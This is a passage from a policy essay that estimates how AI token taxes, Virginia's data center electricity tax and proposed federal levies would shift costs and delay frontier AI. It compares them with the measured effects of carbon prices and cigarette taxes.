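The price of an AI application covers more than the model. Suppose a user pays $100 for a coding assistant. The company that sells it pays $50 to the developer of the underlying model. The developer pays $30 to a cloud provider for computing, and the cloud provider spends $15 of that on chips. These numbers are invented, but the order of payments is typical. A 3 percent tax on the developer's $50 in revenue would be $1.50.

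If the user pays the whole tax, the price of the application rises by 1.5 percent, which few users would notice. If the application company absorbs the tax, it loses 1.5 percent of its revenue. The same $1.50 is 3 percent of what the developer receives, 5 percent of what the cloud provider receives and 10 percent of what the chipmaker receives.

The chipmaker and the cloud provider can best afford it. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer owned by SpaceX, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Nvidia and the big cloud companies make large profits from the infrastructure. A tax on profits would therefore miss the three developers for now. (Anthropic's 19 percent operating margin in the second quarter was an adjusted figure, which leaves out some costs.)

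However, a company with a large margin absorbs a tax only if its customers would otherwise buy less, and Nvidia has many customers who would not owe this tax on their AI sales. Cloud providers have long contracts with developers, so they can keep charging the agreed price. In the first years, the developer, the application companies and the users would probably share most of the tax. An application company that sells flat subscriptions might pay more than its share until it changes its prices. When the cloud contracts are renewed, developers can bargain harder, and cloud providers and chipmakers may end up bearing part of the tax. That part would slow AI very little, as would a compute tax that chipmakers absorb.

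The same token could also be taxed more than once. Suppose a cloud provider resells a developer's model for $100 and pays the developer $80. Both sell access to the model, so if neither gets a credit for the other's tax, the provider owes $3 and the developer owes $2.40, an effective rate of 5.4 percent. A company that sold its own model directly for $100 would owe $3. Counting transactions between affiliated companies reduces this advantage, because a large company then owes tax on some of its internal sales too. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a draft plan from Senator Ron Wyden that would add another charge, on the gross receipts of data center operators.

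Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, objects to this kind of stacking. He relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should tax final purchases and not the goods that companies use to make other goods. Taxing those goods makes companies choose worse production methods, which reduces output. Albrecht compares the compute tax to a 10 percent tariff on car parts that compounds into a 30 percent effective tax on the finished car. A tax compounds that much only if several companies pay it on the same value. If only the developer pays the tax, the increase shrinks before it reaches the user, as in the $100 application example.

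### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the seller passes on the whole tax, the time until falling costs make up for a tax of rate t is

ln(1 + t) / ln(13) years

This is just under three days for a 2 percent tax, four days for the 3 percent revenue charge, two weeks for a 10 percent tax and a little over three months for a 100 percent tax.

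The tax still has an effect after those three days, because AI would be 2 percent cheaper without it on every later day. A customer who can afford a particular use of AI only below a certain price will start about three days later because of the tax. The three-day estimate is for AI of a fixed level of ability. Customers who always want the newest model may see much smaller price cuts, which would take longer to offset the tax.

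Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, makes the opposite prediction. He told Roll Call (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026) that a tax would slow AI down and send it elsewhere, leaving the important decisions to China. A delay of three or four days is too short to change who leads, though he could be right about a large tax.

### The case for taxing tokens

Most supporters of token taxes do not want to slow AI development. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose the tax as a remedy for AI's economic effects. Governments get most of their money from taxes on labor, so they could run short when AI does more of the work. The researchers also fear a repeat of "Engels' pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per worker grew while wages stagnated.

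They prefer tokens to other tax bases for two reasons. Companies already meter tokens for billing, and a government can collect the tax where the customer is. A developer then gains nothing by moving its data centers to a low-tax country, and countries without AI companies also receive revenue.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They don't want to discourage investment in AI, and they rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on FLOP. Albrecht points out that this exemption makes the token tax just a sales tax on AI services for consumers. H.R. 10044 would also tax businesses' use of AI, which it must do to discourage layoffs. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, has called for a token tax on commercial uses of AI, which Irwin and colleagues would exempt.

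A token tax also collects the same amount per token as computing becomes more efficient. If a developer halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax collects half as much on them, even though they may replace just as much human labor. This is a weaker argument for a token tax if the goal is to slow frontier AI, because the harm from a powerful model's existence does not depend on how many people use it. Faivre and Cen conclude that a tax aimed at such harm should be levied close to development.

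### Bad measurements and open models

Tokens are a poor measure of value. A million tokens could be used to design a drug or to make pictures of cats. The same sentence takes a different number of tokens depending on the model and the language, so a flat levy per token would charge speakers of some languages more for the same answer. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asks how anyone would identify a single token.

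H.R. 10044 avoids much of this by taxing the market value of tokens. Two companies that charge the same price for the same answer would owe the same tax, however they count tokens. But market value is easy to determine only when the tokens are sold. For free or internal use, the company and the tax office would have to agree on what the tokens would have sold for.

Developers can also hide tokens. Many models produce long chains of reasoning that the customer never sees, and only the developer knows their length. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of checking. Cloud providers would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on a standard price. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system. The researchers admit that neither of the first two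 methods works yet. The bill's revenue charge makes hidden tokens a less urgent problem, because a company that hides them still owes 3 percent of what its customers pay.

Open-weight models are harder to tax because a company that runs one on its own chips buys no tokens, so there is no bill to check. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding such companies through an international registry of advanced chips and ways of monitoring the chips themselves. Until something like that exists, the tax office would depend largely on the companies to report their own use.

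Few customers would switch to an open model because of a 3 percent tax alone. If an open model costs half as much as a frontier model and does the job well enough, most customers already have a reason to switch. Higher rates would cause more switching, especially if unemployment pushed them up while companies were also trying to cut costs. If customers switched to open models, the tax would fail to slow AI use, but frontier developers would still lose revenue.

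### Less money for the next model

H.R. 10044 would slow the frontier mainly by leaving developers with less money to reinvest, because it does not charge for training. At Anthropic's October revenue rate, the 3 percent charge would be $2.4 billion a year, about a sixth of its adjusted operating margin. If Anthropic bore all of it, raised no money to replace it and cut its compute spending of almost $40 billion a year by the full amount, its compute would fall by 6 percent. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, that would delay Anthropic by about a week. In Tadepalli's model, slower research would add almost six days of delay for each year the tax stayed in force.

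The actual delay would probably be shorter. If customers bore 83 percent of the tax, as in the second row of the table, Anthropic would pay about $400 million, and the initial delay would be little more than a day. Investors could also replace the money lost to the tax. Between January and August 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fast enough to make up for a 3 percent loss in about six days. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, though he said it was against his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, is willing to pay 10 percent on his company's token use.

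Halving Anthropic's compute in this way would take about $20 billion a year, or 25 percent of its revenue, and Anthropic would have to bear all of it. A rate that high would also reduce sales and idle some of the chips that had served customers. Anthropic's contracts commit it to much of this capacity, so it could move those chips to research. A token tax therefore pushes chips toward research, the opposite of what a tax on research compute does, and for a while this shift could partly offset the effect of the lost revenue.

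## Virginia's electricity tax on data centers and other cost increases

Token taxes exist only in proposed legislation, but Virginia has taxed data centers' electricity use since July 1, 2026. Operators owe the state 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax does not single out AI, so the rate is the same for a bank's payment servers as for a cluster of chips training a frontier model. But Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, so if a small cost increase changes what AI builders do, the change should be visible there.

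### A compromise over a bigger tax break

Virginia has attracted data centers with tax breaks for nearly twenty years. The main one exempts servers, cooling equipment and backup generators from sales tax. In the year to June 2025, operators reported investing $48.6 billion in the state and saving $1.94 billion through the exemption, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

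In February 2026, the state Senate proposed ending the data centers' sales tax exemption. The House of Delegates wanted to keep it and add environmental conditions, and Governor Abigail Spanberger also opposed repeal. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, but the legislature adjourned in March without a budget. In June, the Senate proposed a fee based on the centers' emissions, worth about $1.7 billion over two years (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). Its budget leader, Louise Lucas, toured the state collecting complaints about the industry. On June 19, with the state's first government shutdown less than two weeks away, the two chambers settled on the electricity tax. It lasts two years and raises at most $600 million a year. The sales tax exemption stays until at least 2035.

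During the dispute, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that taxing the industry would "effectively halt investment" (Fortune, 2026). It also criticized the final deal. Yet TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* says the industry's lobbyists got essentially what they asked for. At its 2025 level, the exemption still saves the companies about $1.3 billion a year more than the new tax can take.

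### What the tax costs a data center

A site that draws 500 megawatts all year uses 4.38 billion kilowatt-hours, and its owner owes $48 million in electricity tax. An AI data center of that size costs roughly $20 billion to build and equip, including its chips, so a year's tax is about 0.24 percent of that. If exempt equipment makes up the same share of the cost as it did for Virginia's operators in 2025, the sales tax exemption saves the owner about $800 million, enough to cover the electricity tax for more than sixteen years.

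The tax is also small next to the price of computing. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip that many companies still rent, draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so the tax on running one is 1.5 cents an hour. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the rent of an H100 at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, which makes the tax 0.7 percent of the rent. If a developer paid this tax on all its computing and could not pass any of it on, the tax would delay it by about 18 hours, assuming an elasticity of 1 and 24-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

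The tax is a larger share of revenue for a landlord who rents out only the building and its power supply. Large tenants in northern Virginia face asking rents of $160 to $185 per kilowatt a month, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, an article on the property firm CBRE's market data. The tax on a kilowatt used around the clock is $8 a month, or 4 to 5 percent of that rent. Whoever pays the electricity bill owes the tax, but landlords are experimenting with leases that make tenants cover such costs.

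The tax also covers power that operators generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by installing their own gas turbines. They can owe less by buying chips that do more computing per kilowatt-hour. An electricity tax at a fixed rate therefore slows AI less as chips become more efficient.

### The cap and the refunds

The state reaches its $600 million limit when data centers use 54.5 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in a year, an average draw of about 6,200 megawatts. The industry used roughly 5,050 megawatts in 2024, according to News From The States. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the state refunds anything above the limit in the following year, after administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. These refunds lower the effective rate:

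| Electricity used in a year | Tax collected | Refunded | Effective rate per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 terawatt-hours | $495 million | none | 1.1 cents |
| 54.5 terawatt-hours | $600 million | none | 1.1 cents |
| 65 terawatt-hours | $715 million | $115 million | 0.92 cents |
| 80 terawatt-hours | $880 million | $280 million | 0.75 cents |

Above the limit, the industry pays the same total however much it grows. A company that expands still pays more, because its share of that total rises, while its competitors pay less. When the industry uses 80 terawatt-hours, a company that uses a quarter of that electricity pays a net 0.56 cents for one more kilowatt-hour, about half the official rate.

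It is unclear whether the state will reach the $600 million limit in the first year. The first collection brought in $25 million (Kutner, 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*), and October brought in $66.5 million (Schmidt, 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*). To reach the limit by the end of June, the state needs about $64 million a month from November on. October's total may overstate the normal pace because it probably includes late payments for the summer. Data centers would have to draw an average of more than 8,000 megawatts to owe that much for a single month.

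In *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig infers from the refunds that legislators wanted to balance the budget rather than discourage construction. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the revenue may give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centers built. The cap limits that stake, since the state gains no further electricity tax from new data centers once it has collected $600 million.

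### Whether construction is leaving Virginia

No project is publicly known to have left Virginia because of the tax. The most detailed construction figures run only to June 30, the day before the tax took effect. They show capacity under construction up 16.5 percent to 2,420 megawatts in northern Virginia and up 52.3 percent to 2,882 megawatts in Atlanta, which overtook northern Virginia for the first time. CBRE attributes Virginia's slower growth partly to shortages of land, permits and power. Because Atlanta moved ahead before the tax took effect, a wider lead in the next figures would not by itself show that the tax was the cause.

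Some signs suggest that builders were not very worried. Amazon bought land in northern Virginia in March, while the Senate was trying to end the whole exemption. The city of Petersburg, which was selling land for a data center, said in April that no developer had raised the state tax issue, according to SWVA Today. In October, the utility Dominion Energy still expected data center demand to grow (Locke 2026, *Data center demand surges*). A company owned by the investment firm Blackstone did drop its part of a 2,100-acre project in Prince William County, but TaxProf Blog attributes this to local opposition and a flaw in the rezoning.

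The tax's two-year term is another reason to expect little movement. Developers in Atlanta sign tenants for custom-built data centers about two and a half years before completion. A Virginia project on the same schedule that signed its tenant in July 2026 would open after the tax expires. The tax would affect such a project only if the owner expected the legislature to renew or raise it. The legislature might do so, since one of its committees must make recommendations on further revenue from the industry by December 15, 2026. State auditors also estimated in November that the exemption had returned only 22 cents in state taxes for each dollar that companies saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The estimate excludes local property taxes, which are large.

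A larger tax might well move construction away from the state. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it, although the exemption was worth only 4 percent of total investment in 2025. A Georgia review, by contrast, found that 70 percent of data center construction there would have happened without the state's tax breaks, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. Tax rules also affect timing. When Arizona announced a three-year pause on new sales tax exemptions, builders rushed to apply before it began.

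But even the Virginia estimate is about where companies build, and a model trained in Georgia is as capable as one trained in Virginia. A state tax that pushes a project into another state slows AI only if finding new land and a new grid connection delays the project. Because power is scarce in most large markets, that delay could slow AI more than the tax itself.

### National versions

Data centers couldn't avoid a federal tax by moving to another state. In August, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced the Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (H.R. 10102), which would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports. That equals the tax on 176 terawatt-hours, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of American data center use in 2023, so the tax would probably raise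 more today. Virginia data centers would owe it on top of the state tax, bringing the 500-megawatt site's total to $92 million a year.

Senator Ron Wyden's draft excise tax on data center operators' gross receipts would rise with rents, even if electricity use stayed the same, and more efficient chips would not reduce it. The rate would need to be 4 to 5 percent to cost a data center landlord in northern Virginia as much as the state's electricity tax does.

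Wyden's draft would also end several tax breaks, including bonus depreciation, which currently lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. Ending it could matter more than an electricity tax. If a profitable cloud provider had to spread the deduction evenly over five years instead, the delay would cost it about 2.9 percent of the equipment's price, assuming a 21 percent tax rate and an 8 percent annual cost of money. For the equipment in the $20 billion site, that is about $400 million, or eight years of Virginia's tax. A developer without taxable profits would lose little directly, though its cloud provider might charge it more.

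The Tax Foundation, a think tank, objects that ending the deduction could push investment abroad, because the proposal would not apply to data centers outside the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, another think tank, also fears that blocking data centers would send them overseas, but he wants to abolish the subsidies and predicts that companies would build even without subsidies.

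Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has also proposed an energy tax. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so an energy tax has to be very high to raise that cost much. Raising the rent of an H100 by 10 percent would take a tax of about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than a data center usually pays for the electricity itself.

### Chip prices have risen by much more

AI builders have already faced cost increases far larger than Virginia's tax, but tariffs caused few of them. President Trump exempted semiconductors from the broad import tariffs he announced in April 2025, and within two weeks he exempted computers and servers too. In January 2026 he put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for American data centers. The tariffs mostly spared American AI builders, so they provide little evidence of how much cost those builders will absorb.

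The January tariff was mainly a way to collect the government's share of chip sales to China. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling two weaker AI chips there. In December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of its weaker chip, the H20, while its total revenue rose 62 percent from a year before to $57 billion. Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the H20, so the low sales don't show that a 15 percent charge deters buyers. Both charges also replaced restrictions that had blocked the sales, and replacing a ban with a charge makes more computing available, even if the rate is high.

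Scarcity has raised costs more than any of these charges. Reuters reported that Samsung raised the price of a common memory module by 60 percent, from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. According to SemiAnalysis, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That 65-cent increase is more than forty times what the Virginia tax adds to the hourly cost of running an H100. Average asking rents for data center space also rose, by 6.7 percent for the largest tenants across the main American markets in the first half of 2026. At northern Virginia's rents, a rise of that size is about $11 per kilowatt a month, compared with $8 for the tax.

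Companies kept building data centers. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets rose 24.8 percent in the first half of 2026, to a record 7,481 megawatts, and tenants had already reserved over 80 percent of it, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also kept raising their capital spending. Some of that money went to higher prices for memory and chips, so computing capacity grew less than spending did.

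Chip rents rose largely because so many companies wanted chips, and when demand pushes up a price, the quantity bought rises too. Higher purchases at higher prices therefore don't show that AI builders ignore prices, since nobody can observe how much more they would have bought at the old price. A tax raises the cost without any increase in demand, so buyers may respond quite differently. If a tax alone had raised the cost of all of a developer's computing by 38 percent, as much as the H100's rent rose, the delay would be about five weeks at an elasticity of 1.

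Higher prices from scarcity also give chip and memory makers a reason and the money to build more factories. Tax revenue goes to the government, so a tax does not relieve the shortage. A tax that lasts for years could therefore hold back computing more than an equally large price rise from scarcity, which tends to shrink as new supply arrives.

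## What carbon prices and cigarette taxes achieved

Virginia's tax is too new and too small to show how buyers respond to a lasting charge. Carbon and cigarette taxes offer better evidence. Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990, and governments have taxed cigarettes for much longer. Researchers have measured how much both kinds of tax reduced the activity they made more expensive.

### What 21 carbon prices did to emissions

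A government can price carbon by taxing each ton of carbon dioxide or by setting up a trading scheme, in which it caps total emissions and issues permits up to the cap that companies can buy and sell. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, pooled 80 after-the-fact studies of 21 taxes and trading schemes. Most of the studies estimated the effect by comparing places or companies that paid the carbon price with similar ones that did not. At least 17 of the 21 policies lowered emissions, by between 5 and 21 percent, with an average cut of 10.4 percent. Because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, the researchers also looked at only the statistically strongest results, which showed cuts of 4 to 15 percent and an average of 6.8 percent.

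The percentages compare emissions with the path they would otherwise have taken, so a 7 percent cut does not mean another 7 percent every year. In a more skeptical review, Green (2021) concluded that carbon prices generally cut emissions by 0 to 2 percent a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues criticize Green's method, but the two results may be fairly close, because cuts of 1 to 2 percent a year, if they add up, would total 5 to 10 percent after five years.

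British Columbia started its carbon tax in 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars a ton and announced that the rate would rise by $5 a year, reaching $30 in 2012. The tax covered about 70 percent of the province's emissions, and the government returned the revenue through lower income and business taxes. The European Union started an emissions trading scheme in 2005 for power stations, factories and, later, flights. It covers 38 percent of emissions in 30 countries. At first the EU gave away nearly all the permits and issued too many, so the price fell almost to zero in 2007. Emissions cuts grew as the EU tightened the rules.

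| Policy | Average price per ton (2010 US dollars) | Estimated cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's tax | $18 | 5.4% |
| EU trading scheme | $20 | 7.3% |
| Chinese regional trading schemes | under $8 | 13.1% |
| Trading scheme for power plants in the northeastern United States | $3 | 21% |

The cheapest schemes in the table have the largest cuts. The American one began around the time of the shale gas boom, when power companies could replace coal with gas at very little cost. Cutting emissions was probably also cheaper in China than in Europe. A low price can therefore achieve a lot where a good substitute costs about the same, and a higher price may achieve less where there is none. (The correction for publication bias also shrinks the American figure.)

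Raising the price within one country does reduce fuel use more. Earlier reviews found that a 1 percent rise in the price of a fuel reduces its use by 0.31 to 0.85 percent in the long run. Some studies of British Columbia found that people cut back more after a carbon tax increase than after an equal rise in the market price of fuel, perhaps because they expected the tax to last. If AI developers behave the same way, they would respond more to a tax than they have to rising chip rents. But a tax meant to slow AI a great deal would have to be high, and there is little evidence about high carbon prices. Fewer than ten studies cover schemes with an average price above $30.

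### How smokers respond to price

The US National Cancer Institute reports a consensus that large excise tax increases are the most consistently effective way to reduce tobacco use. Demand is still fairly unresponsive to price. *The health, poverty, and financial consequences of a cigarette price increase*, which modeled 500 million male smokers in 13 middle-income countries, cites reviews that put the price elasticity between −0.2 and −0.6, with an average of −0.4. At that average, a 50 percent price increase cuts smoking by about 20 percent, half from people quitting and half from people smoking less.

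When smokers pay 50 percent more per cigarette and buy 20 percent fewer, total spending on cigarettes rises by 20 percent. Conversable Economist's *some economics of tobacco regulation* (2022), a summary of a long academic review, concludes that cigarette taxes are good at raising money but do little to discourage smoking. A health ministry could still consider a 20 percent drop in cigarettes bought a success.

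Economists long believed that young people respond more to cigarette prices than established smokers, who are addicted and usually have more money. *Impact of cigarette tax increase on health and financing outcomes*, a study of four Indian states, assumes an elasticity of −0.8 for smokers aged 15 to 24, and *Cigarette Prices and Smoking Among Youth in 16 African Countries* estimates −1.1 to −1.5. But the review that Conversable Economist summarizes finds that, in the most credible studies, taxes have little effect on whether young people start smoking. Differences by income may matter more for AI than differences by age. The Indian study uses −0.64 for the poorest fifth of smokers and −0.12 for the richest fifth.

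Tobacco companies can also choose how much of a tax to pass on to smokers. In the United States they passed on all of it, according to *Tobacco Taxes and Public Policy to Discourage Smoking*. In Britain they have at times absorbed part of a tax increase on their cheapest brands and raised the price of premium brands by more than the tax. This protects sales to the smokers who are most likely to quit over the price. An AI company could similarly keep its basic subscription cheap and charge business customers more.

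### What happened in Australia

Australia raised its tobacco tax every year, to about 1.50 Australian dollars per cigarette by September 2025. Legal prices almost tripled between 2016 and 2025, and legal consumption fell to less than a third of its 2017 level. The Australian Bureau of Statistics also measured nicotine in wastewater, and its *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) estimates that total nicotine use rose by almost 40 percent while the population grew by 14 percent. The share from illegal sources rose from 12 percent to 80 percent. An elasticity calculated from legal prices and consumption alone, about −1, would therefore miss the growth in illegal use.

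The tax did not cause all of this. The 80 percent includes vapes, which only pharmacies may sell. The *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025) says price differences do not seem to drive the illegal vape market. For tobacco alone, the commissioner estimates that about half of sales are illegal, while the tax office's estimate for the year before was only 25 percent. The loss of revenue is easier to measure. Tobacco tax brought in $16.3 billion in 2019–20 and $7.7 billion in 2024–25, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis*.

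Australia's opposition proposed in September 2026 to cut its tobacco tax by 80 percent. Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) blames the illegal trade on weak enforcement rather than the tax. It points out that in Britain the illegal share fell from 16.9 to 12 percent over two decades of rising taxes, while officials tracked packs through the supply chain. But Britain's tax per cigarette is a little over half of Australia's, so smugglers have less to gain there. A recent crackdown in Queensland supports the case for enforcement. Legal sales there rose by 55 percent, according to The Queenslander's *Legal cigarette sales soar after black market crackdown* (2026).

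A government that taxed AI compute could misjudge the tax's effect if it tracked only legal sales, because taxed compute might fall steeply while developers moved their work to undeclared chips.

### Why the effects grew with time

A driver who pays more for gasoline can skip a few trips this month but will probably keep the same car for years. Power companies and steelmakers take even longer to replace their equipment. In the carbon studies, each additional year of data is associated with an emissions cut about 0.6 percentage points larger, though Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues advise caution about this result. For cigarettes, *Tobacco Taxes and Public Policy to Discourage Smoking* finds that the long-run elasticity is 1.75 times the short-run one, so a short-run elasticity of −0.4 implies a long-run elasticity of −0.7.

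Predictable tax increases help because people buy equipment with future prices in mind. A family choosing a furnace in British Columbia in 2008 could look up what the carbon tax would be in 2012. An AI developer signing a five-year contract for computing capacity would also consider a tax schedule, if it believed the schedule would stay in place.

Given time, AI developers could also replace compute with better algorithms, which would reduce the tax they owe but still let them build models with the same dangerous abilities. The long-run elasticity of compute could therefore be high even if the tax delays those abilities very little. A carbon tax works better when a power company replaces coal with gas, because that switch lowers emissions, which is the purpose of the tax.

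### How carbon taxes ended

Australia began charging large emitters $23 a ton in July 2012. The charge covered about 60 percent of the country's emissions, and the government compensated households with income tax cuts and higher pensions. Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, promised to repeal the charge, won the 2013 election and abolished it in July 2014. Two years was too short for most companies to replace equipment. The promise of repeal also gave them a reason to wait, since a cleaner plant might take decades to pay for itself. Nobody knows how much the charge reduced emissions, because all the studies of it in the meta-analysis have a high risk of bias.

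Canada's consumer carbon charge lasted six years. The federal Liberal government introduced it in 2019 at $20 a ton in provinces without a similar policy, and by 2024 it was $80, or about 18 cents per liter of gasoline. In 2023 the government suspended the charge on heating oil, which is most common in the Atlantic provinces, and other regions then demanded relief too. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". In March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the charge to zero from April 1. British Columbia ended its own consumer carbon tax the same day, after almost 17 years. Canada kept its separate carbon price for large industrial emitters.

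The Canadian government hoped that rebates would protect the charge from political opposition. It returned about 90 percent of the money to households in regular payments, which were equal for families of the same size in the same province. Poorer households usually burn less fuel, so most of them received more than the charge cost them directly. The rebates made the charge fairer but won it few supporters. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed Canadians five times, before and after the charge began, and found that many did not know about the rebate or underestimated it. Telling people the true amount did not increase support and may have reduced it among Conservative voters. In Switzerland, where residents get their carbon rebate as a discount on health insurance, telling people the true amount raised support slightly.

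Other carbon prices survived with exemptions for industries that compete with foreign producers. If a European steel mill closes because of the carbon price and a mill abroad makes the steel instead, the emissions have only moved, which economists call carbon leakage. To prevent this, the EU gave exposed industries free permits. A mill that receives permits for 100 tons and emits 90 can sell the rest, so it still has a reason to install cleaner equipment. But if a mill gets more free permits when it makes more steel, it has little reason to make less. This does limited harm in climate policy, because making the same steel with lower emissions is a success. Slowing AI requires developers to do less frontier research, and free allowances tied to the amount of research would remove their incentive to do less. The companies with the strongest claim to an exemption would also be the ones the tax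 is meant to slow, because they are racing foreign competitors at the frontier.

### Is AI risk like pollution?

A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. A 20 percent cut in a year's emissions therefore prevents 20 percent of the harm from them, and a government can let the market decide who cuts. With compute, it matters who cuts if most of the danger comes from the first model to reach a new level of ability. Suppose five developers use ten units of compute each, and a tax reduces the total by 20 percent. If the four weaker developers each cut 2.5 units and the leader cuts nothing, the first dangerous model arrives on the same day as it would have without the tax.

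felipecalerof gives this as a reason to be wary of a trading scheme for compute. Prices normally have the advantage that the most valuable activities continue, but the essay notes an exception when the companies willing to pay the most also create the most risk. The developer closest to a breakthrough could buy permits from companies with harmless uses for their chips. Total compute would stay under the cap while more of it went to dangerous research. A tax has a milder version of the same problem, because the companies with the least to gain cut back first.

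The pollution analogy works better for harms that grow with the amount of AI in use, such as fraud and job losses. The risk of theft or accidents may also grow with the number of companies that hold a dangerous model. If each of ten companies has an independent 1 percent chance of letting such a model escape, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent, nearly ten times the chance for a single company. The tenth company then adds almost as much risk as the first, so charging all ten makes sense. A uniform tax therefore fits AI risk better if the main danger is that many companies have a new ability than if it is that the ability exists at all.

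Delay is also more useful for AI than for carbon emissions. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for centuries, so emitting a ton one year later prevents very little warming. If a dangerous AI model arrives a year later, researchers and governments have another year to prepare. A tax that only causes delay would be poor climate policy, but it could still be useful for AI if people used the time well.

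A fixed tax rate keeps its effect longer on fuel than on compute. Cars become more efficient by a few percent a year, so a carbon tax adds nearly as much to the cost of a trip next year as it does now. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability six-fold each year, a levy per operation that adds $100 million to the cost of that capability now would add $17 million after one year and less than $3 million after two. To keep the charge constant, the government would have to multiply the rate by six every year, whereas British Columbia took four years to triple its carbon tax rate.

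Leakage could also undermine an AI tax more than it undermines a carbon price. If half of a cut in European steel emissions moves abroad, the other half still helps the climate, but if one untaxed foreign developer trains the dangerous model on schedule, most of the benefit of slowing everyone else may be lost. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods. A similar charge on foreign AI services could protect American developers' sales at home, but it would not apply to a model that a foreign company or government used only for its own research.

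AI developers are also well funded, so they resemble the richest smokers, whose price elasticity is −0.12, more than average smokers. But a tax on AI would be easier to enforce than one on cigarettes, because there are few developers and large data centers are much harder to hide than cartons of cigarettes.

### The tobacco elasticity applied to compute

Suppose a tax raises the price of all the compute that a developer uses by 50 percent. With an elasticity of −0.4, simple multiplication gives a 20 percent cut. For such a large price change it is more accurate to apply the elasticity to each small step of the increase, which gives 1.5⁻⁰·⁴ = 0.85, a cut of 15 percent. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the developer makes up for a cut of that size in 19 days. The other elasticities for smokers give delays between one and five weeks:

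| Elasticity taken from | Value | Cut in compute | Initial delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest fifth of smokers | −0.12 | 5% | 6 days |
| Average smoker | −0.4 | 15% | 19 days |
| Average smoker in the long run | −0.7 | 25% | 33 days |
| Smokers aged 15 to 24 | −0.8 | 28% | 37 days |

In Tadepalli's model, where research needs both compute and labor, a 15 percent cut would add about two weeks of delay for each year of the tax.

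None of these numbers is a forecast, partly because an AI developer may be less able than a smoker to cover the added expense. Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute, about half of its annualized revenue. If it responded to a 50 percent tax like the average smoker, it would cut its purchases by 15 percent, to $34 billion at the old prices, and pay $17 billion in tax. Its total bill would rise by $11 billion a year, to $51 billion, for less compute. Most smokers can find the extra money because cigarettes are a small part of their budget. A developer without willing investors or much higher sales would have to cut far more than 15 percent.

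Other differences between smokers and AI developers suggest a smaller response. Anthropic can't cut its purchases as quickly as a smoker can, because it is tied to its contracts for computing capacity. A developer that cuts back alone may also lose customers and researchers to its competitors, a risk with no equivalent for a smoker who quits. Chip makers might absorb part of the tax, in which case the price would rise by less than the full 50 percent. The response could also be abrupt, because a few boards and their investors decide how much frontier compute to buy, whereas the separate decisions of millions of smokers average out to a fairly stable elasticity. Developers might pay a rising tax for years with almost no cut, then cancel a whole generation of models once it looks unprofitable.

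## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

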